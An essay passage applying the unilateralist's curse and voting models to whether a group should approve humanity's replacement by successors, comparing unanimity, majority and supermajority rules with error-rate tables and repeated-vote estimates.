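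The unilateralist's curse is a reason not to let any single company replace humanity on its own judgement. But under a unanimity rule, one voter who mistakes a good plan for a harmful one can block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. They give the example of the Norse myth in which the god Baldr may leave the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses.

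We can use the model to compare three rules for a group of five people. A harmful replacement here has a true value of −1, and a good one has +1.

| What replacement requires | Chance that a harmful replacement goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person's decision | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three votes out of five | 3% | 3% |
| All five votes | 0.01% | 58% |

If good and harmful proposals are equally common, unanimity is better than majority rule for these five people only if a mistaken replacement is at least 18 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. Some people would accept that ratio, since replacement is permanent. But with eight billion voters, unanimity would block practically every good replacement, while majority rule would almost never lead to a mistake of either kind.

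The advantage of majority rule depends on voters making independent errors. If companies persuaded most people that unconscious machines were happy, the majority would share one mistake and the few who disagreed would be right. A supermajority rule would let those few block replacement only if there were enough of them. Within this model, the possibility of shared errors is therefore the best reason to take a very small minority seriously.

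Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act or block alone should hold a majority vote, or at least allow for their own fallibility. A voter about to block replacement alone should ask how likely it is that she is right and everyone else is wrong. This advice is meant for people acting for the common good, and it suits someone who objects because she expects the successors to be unhappy. But a woman who refuses to be sterilised is not making a forecast, so she has no reason to give way just because eight billion people disagree with her.

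If people can reconsider refusal but not replacement, they may vote many times, and opponents of replacement have to win every vote to prevent it. For the five people in the example, majority rule has a 3 per cent chance of approving a harmful replacement in a single vote. Over twenty votes, the chance of approving it at least once rises to about 47 per cent, assuming that their errors are independent from one vote to the next.

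Requiring four votes out of five would cut that chance to about 5 per cent. In any one vote, the group would have about an 18 per cent chance of blocking a good replacement, but it would almost certainly approve it within three votes. Real voters tend to repeat their mistakes, so further votes would correct fewer wrong refusals and add less risk than these figures suggest. Unanimity would work even better for a group of five, but if eight billion voters had to agree, they would keep blocking a good replacement however often they voted.
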